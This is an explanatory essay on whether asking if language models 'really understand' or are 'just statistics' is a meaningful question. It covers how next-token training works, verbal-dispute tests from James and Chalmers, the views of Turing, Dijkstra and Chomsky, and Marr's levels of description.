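# Whether "Real Understanding or Just Statistics?" Is a Meaningful Question About Language Models

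## What the question asks and how a language model works

A language model is a neural network trained to assign probabilities to possible next pieces of a text. The network is a mathematical function with billions of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to follow instructions and complete tasks. People have argued for years over whether such systems understand language as humans do or are "just doing statistics". There is also a smaller debate over whether that contrast marks a real difference, a confusion or only a choice of words.

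Suppose a doctor types her notes on a patient with a fever, a stiff neck and an aversion to bright light into a language model, and it correctly replies that meningitis is the most likely cause. One of her colleagues says that the model understood the case, while another says that it computed which words were likely to come next. Both have read the code, and they agree about the training data, the arithmetic and the correctness of the answer. They would also agree about every number the network computed if they were shown a printout. At first, it is hard to see what they still disagree about.

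Researchers have long disagreed about whether language models can understand language, and a 2022 survey found them almost evenly split. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) reports that the survey asked researchers in natural-language processing whether some model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of the 480 who answered, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. Models have improved enormously since then, but the question was about what is possible in principle, and respondents had to decide for themselves which senses of "understand" were trivial.

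### Predicting the next token

The machinery behind "computed which words were likely" is simple enough to follow with a pencil. A model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer cuts into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The network turns each of these into a vector, a longer list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer an operation called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into every token's vector, so that the vector for "bat" comes out differently if "baseball" stood earlier in the passage. At the top the network produces a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to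 one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Writing is then a loop. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the probability of the whole text, a decomposition that *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) sets out formally:

$$p(u_1 \dots u_T) = p(\text{end} \mid u_1 \dots u_T)\,\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(u_t \mid u_1 \dots u_{t-1})$$

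Any probability distribution over texts, even one that described a human writer's habits, can be expressed as probabilities for each token given the tokens before it. So we can learn little about what produces the probabilities from the one-token-at-a-time format alone.

Training compares the model's probabilities at each position in existing text with the token that came next. For example, if the vocabulary had only three words, the model might continue "Fever, a stiff neck and an aversion to light suggest …" with probabilities of 0.60 for "meningitis", 0.25 for "migraine" and 0.15 for "influenza". Training reduces a number called the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct word. If the text continues with "meningitis", the loss is −ln 0.60 ≈ 0.51. If the model had given "meningitis" a probability of only 0.01, the loss would have been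 about 4.61.

Training uses calculus to find whether each score should go up or down. With softmax and this loss, the error signal for a score is the word's probability minus its target, which is 1 for the word that occurred and 0 for the rest.

| Word | Probability | Target | Error signal | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| meningitis | 0.60 | 1 | −0.40 | 0.73 |
| migraine | 0.25 | 0 | +0.25 | 0.16 |
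| influenza | 0.15 | 0 | +0.15 | 0.11 |

A negative signal means that raising the score would lower the loss. The last column shows the effect of subtracting each full signal from its score once, which brings the loss to about 0.31. Real training cannot set the scores directly, because they depend on the weights. Backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus to carry the signals back through the layers and calculate how the loss would change if each weight changed a little. The training program then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the procedure, often over trillions of tokens.

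This step uses only the model's own probabilities and the token that came next in the text. It refers to neither bacteria nor patients, which is why the second colleague's description is persuasive. The first colleague can reply that the same weights are used for every other sentence in the data, including textbook chapters on brain infections, so a change that improves predictions here but worsens them elsewhere tends not to last. What this pressure produces inside the network is a factual question that can't be answered from the training rule alone.

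### What later training adds

A network that has completed only this first stage is called a base model. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe base models as good at continuing text plausibly but unreliable at following instructions or holding a conversation. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) adds that a researcher can tell from a base model's probabilities which sentences are grammatical, but that the model appears unable to say which ones are when asked directly.

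Developers then train the model further. Instruction tuning keeps the next-token method but uses text made up of requests paired with good replies. In training on human preferences, people rate the model's outputs, and the procedure makes the kind of output they favoured more probable. Reinforcement learning on tasks can work without a reference text. The model writes out its working and an answer to, say, a mathematics problem, a program checks the answer, and the update makes the tokens of successful attempts more probable. Keller and Eisenmann's "reasoning" models, which produce a long run of intermediate tokens before they respond, are trained in this last way.

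This further training changes what "likely" means. When a base model assigns 0.60 to "meningitis", the figure is an estimate of how often writers of such texts would continue with that word. In the finished chatbot, the same figure also reflects which replies raters preferred and which answers passed a check. The second colleague can still say that the model computed probabilities and picked a word, but would be wrong to add that these are the probabilities of what a person would have written.

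### Four things "statistical" can mean

When the second colleague calls the model statistical, the adjective could apply to any of the following:

1. the training data, a sample of text in which some words occur together more often than others;
2. the training objective, which is to lower the average loss over that sample;
3. the internal mechanism, meaning whatever the trained network does between taking in the doctor's notes and producing its scores;
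4. the form of the output, a probability for each token.

Nobody in the debate disputes that the data, the objective and the output are statistical. Many current models train on images and sound as well as text, and reinforcement learning replaces the average loss with an average reward, which is still a statistical quantity but not one about text.

An older kind of language model, the n-gram model, is built around a table of how often each word followed the two or three words before it. It predicts the next word by looking up the row for the preceding words, so its mechanism is fully statistical. A trained neural network instead evaluates a fixed function, with no such table and no counting when it runs. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) shows that for a common type of network this function is made of flat pieces joined at their edges, and grants that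 neural networks, taken literally, "really are sophisticated curve fitters". That description applies whether the curve follows the way a disease develops or some accidental feature of how doctors write. Freeborn argues that curve fitters of this kind often do achieve a limited, fragmented sort of understanding.

Futrell and Mahowald (2026) argue in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that one cannot infer the mechanism from the other three. A probabilistic context-free grammar is a counterexample to such an inference. It is a set of rules for building sentences out of nested phrases, with a probability attached to each rule. It assigns probabilities to strings of words, and programs can learn such grammars from strings, yet its mechanism is a system of hierarchical rules. Millière and Buckner distinguish properties a model has before training (its architecture, data and objective) from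 properties of the trained model (its behaviour and its mechanisms). Properties of the first kind can set limits, and there are mathematical proofs that certain network designs cannot perform certain computations under given constraints. Within those limits, identifying the mechanism requires examining the inside of the trained network.

Researchers who have studied how models produce their answers report a mixture of mechanisms. A model that continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" has to connect the verb with "keys" and ignore the nearer noun. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which erasing information about singular and plural from a model's internal states impaired its subject-verb agreement, which means the model was using that information. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) uses findings from this line of research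 to challenge the view that models rely solely on superficial statistics. But models also pick up shortcuts, and evidence that a model represents grammatical number does little to show that it represents a disease. "The mechanism is just statistics" is therefore a hypothesis about particular models and tasks, and it might hold for one diagnosis but not another.

### Understanding, predictive competence and intentionality

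The word "understand" is no clearer than "statistical". Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, treat understanding as a relation between a system and a target. They show why the word is unclear with two programs that predict how far a dropped object falls in a given time. One program holds a table of observed distances and gets 83% of a test right. The other computes $d = \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$, ignores air resistance and gets 76%. Two scientists can agree on all of this and disagree about which program understands falling objects better. The first program does if understanding consists in good performance, but the second does if performance is only evidence of the right internal structure, because its formula captures how distance depends on time.

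This report distinguishes three senses of "understanding". In the behavioural sense, a system understands a subject when it performs well across a wide range of tasks in that subject, including unfamiliar ones. In the mechanistic sense, it must also have an internal structure that captures how the parts of the subject depend on one another and that helps produce its answers. In the conscious sense, understanding requires experience. Mitchell and Krakauer report one such argument, that understanding the word "tickle" means connecting it with a sensation, which no number of further words can replace. The doctor's two colleagues may be using different senses, or they may both be using the mechanistic sense and disagree about what is inside the network.

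Predictive competence is the ability to predict correctly what comes next in a domain, including in new cases. When asked about a time missing from the table, the table program fails and the formula still works, even though the formula scored lower on the original test. BERT, an early language model, reached nearly human performance on a test of reasoning about arguments, but researchers then found that words such as "not" gave away many of the answers. Mitchell and Krakauer note that when the researchers removed those cues, BERT's performance fell almost to random guessing. A high score therefore gives the doctor only some grounds for trust. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a doctor in her position who refuses to use any mental vocabulary about the model and looks instead at its track record, perhaps 95% on a diagnostic benchmark. But her next patient is a new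 case, and trusting the model there requires something that persists from the old cases to the new one.

People disagree about whether predictive competence already amounts to understanding. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) distinguish the two in *Why We Care About Understanding*, where competence concerns what someone succeeds in doing and understanding concerns how their mind is organised. They think people look for understanding because it is a quicker guide to robust competence than a long record of successes.

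Intentionality is the property of being about something, as a belief can be about Paris. Despite the name, it has no special connection to acting on purpose. Philosophers call intentionality derived when a thing gets it from the people who make or use that thing. A road sign with a leaping deer is about deer only because drivers and highway authorities treat it that way. Original intentionality is intentionality that a thing has by itself, and most philosophers who use the distinction think human thoughts have it.

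The word "meningitis" on the doctor's screen is about a disease, at least for the doctor who reads it. Is anything inside the model also about that disease, whether or not anyone reads the output? Someone can accept that the word has derived intentionality and still deny that the model has original intentionality. Millière and Buckner report that the philosopher Emma Borg takes this position, holding that a model's sentences inherit their content from the community of human speakers.

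Being able to predict something well does not obviously give a system original intentionality. In the nineteenth century, engineers built brass machines of wheels and pulleys that predicted the tides well. Most people would say that the machines' dials were about the sea only because the builders had made them so.

### Three ways a question can fail

"Real understanding or just statistics?" might be a bad question in one of three ways, and each calls for a different response.

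The question might have no answer, like the question of what lies north of the North Pole. The AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas comes close to saying this. *Understanding without Consciousness* (2026) reports his view that nobody has objective access to the inner states of any mind, human or artificial, so the distinction between "real" and "fake" understanding is ill-posed. If he is right, no experiment could help the two colleagues answer the question, and they should stop trying.

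A question can also have an answer that depends only on the choice of a word. In 2006 astronomers adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto, though Pluto itself had not changed. Anyone who accepted every measurement of its orbit and mass but still called it a planet was in a verbal dispute with the astronomers, which disappears when both sides say what they mean by the word. The colleagues' agreement about the code doesn't show that their quarrel is verbal, because two people can read the same program and weights and still disagree about what the network's internal states track, much as two people can examine the same brain and disagree about what its states track.

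The remaining possibility is that the question combines several questions with different answers. Freeborn distinguishes whether a language model understands language from whether it thereby understands the world, and thinks that conflating the two has confused the debate. The medical case divides further, because the model might handle English well and represent some of what links an infection to its symptoms, yet have no grasp of what this patient is going through. Chen and colleagues would also ask whether the question is about the bare network, the network with a search tool, or the network together with the doctor who chose what to put in her notes. These questions need to be separated, and some may then turn out to be empty or verbal while others have plain factual answers.

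### The four positions

The first position is that the question is empty or only about words, because once the facts about a model's behaviour and workings are known, there is no further fact about "real" understanding. The second is that "just statistics" confuses levels of description, because it treats how engineers trained a model, or the form of its output, as a full account of what the model does. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy. The third is that understanding needs more than prediction, for instance experience, contact with the world or an intention to communicate. On this view, a system without it is at best what the linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors named a "stochastic parrot". The fourth is that the question should be kept but restated, because the word "understanding" helps people decide whom or what to trust, provided that they say which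 kind of understanding they mean and of what.

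## The view that the question is empty or only about words

The suspicion that some long disputes are empty is older than computers. In the lecture *What Pragmatism Means* (1907), William James describes coming back from a walk to find a camping party arguing about a squirrel. The squirrel clings to one side of a tree trunk while a man stands on the other. The man runs round the tree to see it, but the squirrel moves just as fast and always keeps the trunk between them. He certainly goes round the tree, and the squirrel is on the tree, but does he go round the squirrel? The party was evenly split and wanted James to break the tie.

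James told them the answer depended on what they meant by "going round". If it means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, the man does go round. If it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it and to its left, he does not, because its belly faces him the whole time. One or two of the campers called this a "shuffling evasion" and insisted they meant plain English "round", but most of them thought the matter closed.

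The campers agreed about where the man and the squirrel were at every moment, so watching longer could not have settled their dispute. People who dismiss the question about language models think the doctor's two colleagues are in the same position, or would be if they knew enough. Their best argument is that past use of the word "understand" doesn't settle whether it applies to a language model. People learned the word among other people, in whom giving good answers, having a mind organised in a certain way, living in the world that the words describe and having experiences nearly always occur together, so nobody had to decide which of these the word required. A language model may have some of them without the others. Once someone has listed which ones it has, they argue, there is no further fact about whether it *really* understands.

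James drew a general method from the squirrel case. The method is to ask what practical difference it would make if one side of a dispute were right and the other wrong. If it would make none, the dispute is idle. He approvingly cites an example from the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald. Chemists had long argued over certain substances that behaved as if they had two structures at once. Some thought a hydrogen atom moved back and forth inside a single compound, while others thought the substance was a mixture of two compounds. Ostwald thought no experiment could ever decide between these views, and compared the chemists to people arguing over whether a brownie or an elf makes dough rise.

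Ostwald was wrong to call the chemists' dispute empty. In 1911 Ludwig Knorr isolated the two forms of one of the disputed substances, acetoacetic ester, by working at very low temperatures. The chemists had been arguing about something real before anyone could settle it. The same could be true of an argument about what goes on inside a neural network, so the fact that nobody can currently think of an experiment to settle it is not enough to show that it is empty.

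### Turing, Dijkstra and Chomsky

Alan Turing, Edsger Dijkstra and Noam Chomsky made different points on this subject, though people often quote them together. Turing, the mathematician who helped found computer science, was worried about vagueness. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) observed that if common usage fixes the meanings of "machine" and "think", then the way to answer "Can machines think?" is to run an opinion poll, which he considered absurd. He called the question "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and proposed a different one, based on an imitation game. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. A machine then takes the man's place, and the new question is whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator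 would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes.

Turing did think something was at stake. *Chomsky's misreading of Turing* (2013), a blog post, criticises Chomsky for taking the "meaningless" remark as a sign that Turing found the subject uninteresting, when he plainly cared about it a great deal. Turing also admits that he can't drop the original question altogether, because people will disagree about whether his game is a suitable substitute. He considers the objection that a machine might do something that ought to count as thinking but is very different from what people do. He calls this objection "a very strong one", and sets it aside only because it would not matter for a machine that played the game well.

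In the same passage, Turing predicts that by about 2000 word use and educated opinion will have changed so much that people can speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. That part has not come true. The science writer Philip Ball, in *Was the Turing test always meaningless?*, still contradicts people who say that language models think like humans. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, considers word use and educated opinion separately, and finds that some ordinary users already treat models as intelligent, while some experts hold that models lack important features of intelligence.

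Turing's sentence covers both a change in how people use words and a change in educated opinion, and these also bear differently on whether the question is only about words. When English speakers began to say that aeroplanes fly, they changed how they used a word but learned nothing about aeroplanes. A change in educated opinion would be different, because the opinion would have to be about something. Rapaport concludes that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether people take a model to be intelligent, because the social and moral problems come from people taking its output at face value.

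Dijkstra (1984), a Dutch computer scientist, objects instead to the question's relevance. In *The threats to computing science*, he says that whether machines can think is "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". His talk is about what distracts computer scientists from their proper work, which he takes to be designing mechanisms simple enough for people to keep under control. A question that is irrelevant to that work can still have a good answer and matter to other people.

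Most people who repeat the remark about submarines use it to make a point about language. English speakers don't usually say that submarines swim, while Russian speakers use one verb, *plavat'*, for both swimmers and ships, and neither group is mistaken about submarines. Chomsky, a linguist, argues this way. In a passage that the quotation site Quotewise reproduces, he compares asking whether a computer plays chess or translates Chinese with asking whether aeroplanes or people can fly. He calls these questions "of decision, not fact", because answering them means deciding whether to extend a familiar word to a new case.

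Chomsky gave the same answer about ChatGPT in a conversation on the Practical Wisdom Podcast, *ChatGPT, Universal Grammar and the Human Mind*. He says people can call what it does thinking if they want to, just as they can say that submarines swim. But he also says that such programs find statistical regularities in huge amounts of data, that the result is "high-tech plagiarism", and that they do just as well with impossible systems as with possible ones. In his linguistics, an impossible language is one that no child could acquire in the normal way. His position is therefore partly factual, since the truth of these claims doesn't depend on how anyone uses the word "think", and researchers can test the last of them. In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues trained small models on artificial impossible languages and found that the models learned them less readily than English, so that claim may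 be wrong.

Nintil's *All aboard the Turing Submarine*, another blog post, objects that people use the comparison to shut down discussion of what a machine is really doing. This seems right. We know that a submarine moves by propeller and does not flex its body, so the only thing left to decide is whether to call that swimming. Nobody has a comparably complete account of how a large language model arrives at its answers. The comparison makes the question look empty partly because we already understand how submarines work.

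### Extending words to unfamiliar things

On the podcast, Chomsky also mentions the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that we say people think, and perhaps say the same of dolls and spirits. In his later work, Wittgenstein held that to find out what a word means, we should look at how people use it in shared activities, which he called language games. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) surveys a growing number of attempts to apply this idea to language models. One of the most widely read is *Talking About Large Language Models* by the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, which first appeared in 2022.

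Suppose someone types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and the model continues with "Neil Armstrong". Shanahan says that, strictly, the person has asked which words are likely to come next, given how words are distributed in a vast body of human writing. When we say that a friend knows who first walked on the Moon, we assume that she lives in the same world as we do, can check the answer, and can change her mind when she turns out to be wrong. Shanahan argues that a bare model, which only produces continuations, has too little of this background for "knows" to apply in the usual way. He distinguishes the bare model from the larger system that developers build around it, and thinks the word becomes less misleading as the system gains ways to consult the world, such as a search tool, a camera or a robot body.

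Many readers took Shanahan for a deflationist, someone who thinks that people should describe models only in statistical or mathematical terms. In a short 2024 note, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, he denies holding a reductionist view of models and says that the original paper belonged to a project about the use and misuse of words, in the spirit of the later Wittgenstein, and not to metaphysics. On this reading, the issue is how to extend words such as "know", "believe" and "understand", which everyone learned from other humans, to something that converses fluently but has nothing like a human life. The reading also holds that the established use of these words does not settle the answer, and that there is no hidden essence of understanding that would settle it.

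This is close to Chomsky's view, but Shanahan thinks that people can extend a word well or badly. Someone who hears that a new assistant "understands" a patient's case will expect it to remember the patient tomorrow, to notice if the notes contradict the scan and to ask when something is missing. If a system does none of this, the word misleads the listener even if each of the system's answers is correct. Choosing to say "understands" can therefore have consequences that choosing between "swim" and "sail" does not.

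Fenoglio takes a harder line, developing the philosopher Robert Brandom's idea that to assert something is to take on a commitment that others can challenge and hold one to. Taking on commitments requires a position in a practice where people assess one another and bear consequences. Fenoglio argues that no behavioural evidence can show that a system occupies such a position, so a more capable model would be no closer to it. This turns the Wittgensteinian approach from a way of dismissing the question into the beginning of an answer. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems the required standing. If they could, a system might come to understand a contract through a change in human arrangements, with no change in the system itself, which would be odd.

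### Banning the disputed word

James settled the squirrel case by noticing an ambiguity. The philosopher David Chalmers turned that move into a general test in a 2011 paper, *Verbal Disputes*. He counts a dispute over a sentence as verbal when it arises wholly because the two sides disagree about what some word in the sentence means. To test for this, the two sides stop using the word and look for a sentence they still disagree about as part of the original dispute. If they find one, the dispute was not wholly verbal. If they can't, it was, unless the word is so basic that no other words can express what is at issue. Chalmers calls disputes over such words bedrock disputes, and his candidates include disputes about consciousness and about what people ought to do.

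Under the test, the campers in the squirrel dispute can't use the phrase "go round". They can still ask whether the man was north, east, south and west of the squirrel in turn, and whether he was in front of it, to its right, behind it and to its left. Everyone answers yes to the first question and no to the second, so no disagreement remains.

"The model understands this contract" gives a different result. Suppose a supply contract lets the seller cancel if payment is more than 30 days late, unless a bank failure caused the delay. The buyer's bank collapses, the payment arrives 41 days late, and a language model correctly says the seller may not cancel. Amara, a lawyer, says the model understands the contract, and her partner Ben says it doesn't. They agree to ban "understand", along with "grasp", "comprehend" and "really know what it means", so that they don't repeat the same argument with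 a synonym. At least four disagreements might remain.

| Possible disagreement | A sentence without the banned words | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Success on new cases | The model would answer at least 90 of 100 altered versions of the contract correctly. | Writing the versions and counting the correct answers |
| Internal mechanism | A state inside the model tracks whether the bank-failure exception applies, and the answer depends on that state. | Changing the state and checking whether the answer changes to match |
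| Aboutness | Something in the model is about this buyer's debt, whether or not anyone reads the output. | A theory of what makes a state about something, plus facts about the model |
| Experience | There is something it is like to be the model as it processes the contract. | No test that both sides would accept |

Suppose Ben expects the model to fail most of the altered versions. The lawyers change the deadlines, swap the parties and add exceptions to the exceptions, and the model gets 94 of the 100 right. Ben accepts this but suspects that the model is responding to stock legal phrases. A researcher then finds an internal state that differs according to whether the exception applies. When the researcher alters this state, the model switches to answering that the seller may cancel, while its other answers about the contract stay the same. This is good evidence against Ben's suspicion. Both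 findings are factual, and Amara and Ben could have disagreed about either while agreeing on what every word means.

It is harder to tell whether their disagreement about aboutness is verbal. They can run the test again and ban "about", "refers" and "means". They can still discuss facts such as how the buyer's debt led to the text in front of the model, how the model's internal states came to respond to debts in general, and how the lawyers use its output. If they agree on all of these and still disagree about aboutness, their dispute may be verbal, or aboutness may be a bedrock notion, too basic to explain in other terms, and they can't use the test to find out which. They may be stuck on the question of experience. Ben denies that there is anything it is like to be the model, and Amara is not so sure. Neither can put the disagreement in more basic terms, yet few people would conclude that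 they are arguing only about a word.

Amara and Ben are in the campers' position only if they agree about all four sentences but still differ over whether to say the model "understands". The list may also be incomplete. Fenoglio would probably add the question of whether anyone can hold the model to its reading of the contract.

In *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, the slides for a debate at New York University, Chalmers (2023) applies this way of thinking to language models. He distinguishes "b-understanding", which is behaving as if one understands, from "e-understanding", which is experiencing as if one understands. He suggests that current models may have the first but not the second. Beyond that, he says, whether they *really* understand becomes "at some point" a verbal question. On the last slide he answers "no" to whether models need senses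 to think and understand at all, and "mu" to whether current models understand. "Mu" comes from a Zen story about whether a dog has Buddha-nature, and English-speaking writers often use it to mean that a question deserves neither yes nor no because it is badly framed.

The two terms on the slides leave out the middle rows of the table. Amara and Ben disagreed about whether the model was responding to stock phrases. They agreed about its behaviour and weren't discussing its experience, but a researcher could still show that one of them was wrong. By Chalmers's own 2011 test, this part of "do they really understand?" is not verbal. The slides are brief, though, and the phrase "at some point" allows for factual questions to come first.

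Chalmers discusses them more in his later work. In the abstract of his Montreal talk, *Stochastic Parrots or Emergent Reasoners* (2024), he says he will distinguish several kinds of understanding that models may or may not have. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes that researchers use a system's mechanisms and behaviour to work out what it believes, wants and considers likely. *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025) introduces "quasi-beliefs". A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour makes sense when we interpret it as having that belief, whether or not it really has it. This lets people make definite claims about a model without first settling what real belief requires. Chalmers now seems more interested in replacing the question with narrower, answerable ones than in refusing it.

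### Chatbot Z

If the dispute about understanding is verbal, it should be possible to say which two meanings the sides have in mind. Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024), in *Do Zombies Understand?*, try to identify them by asking whether an imaginary chatbot called Z understands. Anyone can inspect Z's code, training data and weights. It runs on ordinary hardware, performs only mathematical operations, and does better than humans on every existing or future language test. It also seems to have no conscious experience.

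Goldstein and Stanovsky claim that people who disagree about whether language models understand have been answering different questions. In their view, those who say yes are using a functional definition, on which a system understands a task if it performs as well as a human expert, while those who say no are using a definition that also requires consciousness. They don't argue for either definition, but claim that each leads to its own research programme, the functional one to ever harder tests and the other to the neuroscience of consciousness.

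To show that real people hold the second definition, they quote the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it had felt. Jefferson is a good example. They also quote a passage by Emily Bender and her co-authors, the critics who coined "stochastic parrot", but that passage is about people recognising one another's beliefs, sharing common ground and intending to communicate, and does not mention experience. Someone could hold that communication requires intentions but that intentions do not require consciousness, so the two definitions do not cover everyone in the debate.

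The comparison with zombies contributes to the problem. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a human but has no experience. Consciousness is the only difference between them, so it must be the reason if someone denies that a zombie understands. Goldstein and Stanovsky draw the same conclusion about people who deny that Z understands. But Z is a computer program with no body, and it learned about the world from data that people gave it. Someone could deny that Z understands because of any of these differences and have no view about consciousness.

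Goldstein and Stanovsky consider the objection that understanding might depend on how Z, their hypothetical system, works inside. They reply that if Z relied on accidental patterns in its data, it would fail some test that lacked those patterns. If it had memorised its answers, its finite memory would run out, because people can produce endlessly many new sentences. Z never fails by definition, so they conclude that it works in neither way. This rules out some bad mechanisms, but it doesn't show that the remaining ones are all equally good. The argument also depends on Z's perfect record. No actual model is guaranteed to pass every future test, so how it works is still relevant to what it will do next. Much of the real debate is about this, and stipulating that Z never fails leaves it out. The thought experiment does show that some people who agree about performance will still disagree about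 whether understanding requires consciousness, but it doesn't show that they were disagreeing about this all along.

Goldstein and Stanovsky's account of how AI researchers have used tests raises a similar doubt. Chess was a benchmark for understanding for nearly fifty years, until programs beat the best players and researchers turned to Go. After models reached very high scores on SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, researchers developed fewer and fewer new models for it. Goldstein and Stanovsky describe this as moving the goalposts. If understanding chess simply is playing it as well as an expert, then programs understand chess and people should say so. But researchers may instead have expected that only a system with broader abilities could play chess well, and dropped chess as a test when this turned out to be false. In that case they kept the same definition of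 understanding and changed their minds about what counts as evidence for it.

### What a verbal dispute leaves behind

The main objection to dismissing the question is that a dispute can be only partly about words, and that part may be the smaller one. Amara and Ben used "understand" in different senses, but they also disagreed about how well the model would do on 100 new contracts. If they had been told at the start that they only disagreed about a definition, they might never have found out who was right about the contracts. James himself says that when a dispute is serious, we should be able to show what practical difference it makes. Nothing practical depends on who wins the campers' argument about the squirrel, but a lawyer who wrongly relies on a model's reading of a contract may cost a client a lot of money. By James's test, the question should not be dismissed, at least until someone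 has separated the verbal part from the factual one.

The other objection is that people who agree on the facts can still have a substantive disagreement about which word to use. People who agree about every detail of waterboarding can still argue over whether it is torture, and the answer matters because the law forbids torture. The philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell call such an argument a metalinguistic negotiation, meaning a dispute about how people should use a word. The word "understand" matters in a similar way, because we let people sign contracts, give consent and advise others partly on the ground that they understand what they are doing. If Amara and Ben agree on all four sentences in the table, they may still seriously disagree about whether a system like this should have the standing we give people who understand.

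Defenders of the dismissive view can accept most of this. They can point out that Amara and Ben made progress only after they stopped saying "understand", and that every factual question they found had a clearer name. To decide which concept deserves the word, Chalmers advises in *Verbal Disputes*, we should ask what we want the concept to do and then see what could do it. A law firm might need a word for systems it can rely on to read contracts correctly, while someone who worries about mistreating machines might need one for systems that have experiences. They can choose different concepts without either being wrong about what understanding "really" is. On this view, the dispute over waterboarding would also go better if people argued openly about what the law should forbid.

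A critic might answer that a word can refer to something before anyone knows what that thing is. People called certain lumps of metal "gold" long before chemists discovered what gold atoms have in common. When two prospectors disagreed over whether a yellow lump was gold, one of them was wrong, even if neither could have defined gold well. Perhaps "understanding" is like this, and a single underlying condition explains why people who understand a contract can apply it to new cases, explain it and notice when someone has broken it. Whether a model has the same condition would then be a factual question, however people use the word. But we can ask that question without the word "understanding", by asking whether whatever explains these abilities in people is also present in the model. If nobody finds a single condition behind the human abilities, the comparison with gold fails, and we have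 to ask about each ability separately.

The reply works against someone who insists that there is a further fact about real understanding even after every other fact is known, since such a person can't say what that fact would be. It doesn't support telling the doctor's colleagues to stop arguing, because they don't yet know all the other facts. They know the code and agree about one diagnosis, but they don't know how the model reached it or whether it would diagnose the next patient correctly.

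## The view that "just statistics" confuses levels of description

The doctor's second colleague says that the model only computed which words were likely to come next, and concludes that it did not understand the case. People who think "just statistics" confuses levels of description agree that the model computed likely next words, but they deny that the conclusion follows. On their view, "it computes probabilities" and "it understands the case" describe the same system at two levels, and both can be true.

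### A calculator that moves charges and adds

Most talk of levels goes back to the neuroscientist David Marr's 1982 book *Vision*. As Keller and Eisenmann summarise him, a full account of an information-processing system has to cover three levels: which problem the system solves and why (computational), what procedure it uses and how it represents the problem (algorithmic), and what physical material carries the procedure out (implementational).

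Suppose someone types 7 + 5 into a pocket calculator and gets 12. At the implementational level, charges move through transistors. At the algorithmic level, a simple calculator represents the numbers in binary as 0111 and 0101 and adds them column by column from the right, carrying a 1 whenever a column totals two or more, which gives 1100. At the computational level, it adds, and 12 is correct because of what addition is, whatever the transistors are made of. An engineer who says "it only moves charges around" is telling the truth but hasn't shown that the calculator doesn't add, because moving charges in that arrangement is how it adds.

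| Level | The calculator | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Adds numbers | Gives probabilities for the next token and, after further training, favours replies that raters or checking programs approve |
| Algorithmic | Adds binary columns and carries | Runs whatever procedure its weights amount to, which researchers know only in part |
| Implementational | Charges move through one small chip | Charges move through many large chips |

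The same procedure can also run on very different materials. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) gives the examples of Python code on a MacBook, C++ on a PC, and a person sorting index cards by hand.

Two descriptions at the same level can compete, however. Another calculator might store the sum of every pair of numbers up to 99 and look the answer up. Like the first, it adds and moves charges, but "it carries" and "it looks the sum up" can't both be true of how one machine got 12. If the second colleague uses "just statistics" to refer to the training objective or the form of the output, the phrase doesn't rule out understanding in the mechanistic sense. If the colleague means that the model got from the notes to "meningitis" only through associations between words, that is a claim about the algorithm, and it competes with the claim that the model used something about the disease. We can't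 use Marr's levels to decide which of these two claims is right.

Some critics of language models use Marr to make this point. Futrell and Mahowald report that several of their commentators accept that models may behave like people at the computational level, but deny that this tells us how people process sentences. One commentator, Resnik, points out that sharks find prey by sensing electric fields while dolphins use echoes. Futrell and Mahowald reply that scientists who study dolphins would still learn a lot from sharks, but they agree that similar behaviour doesn't guarantee a similar mechanism.

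Marr's scheme is disputed. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that other researchers divide the levels differently, and that neural networks make it harder to separate algorithm from implementation. One could call a network's multiplications its algorithm, or call them the implementation of a more readable algorithm. The argument about "just statistics" still holds, because it depends only on the weaker claim that a true low-level description doesn't exclude a higher-level one.

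### The redescription fallacy

Millière and Buckner apply the point to training. In their account, the redescription fallacy is to reason that because developers trained a model to reduce its error in predicting the next token, predicting tokens is all the model does, and it therefore can't have a sophisticated ability such as reasoning. They think this argument ignores later training, which optimises the model for other things, and confuses the objective that shaped a system with a complete description of what the system does.

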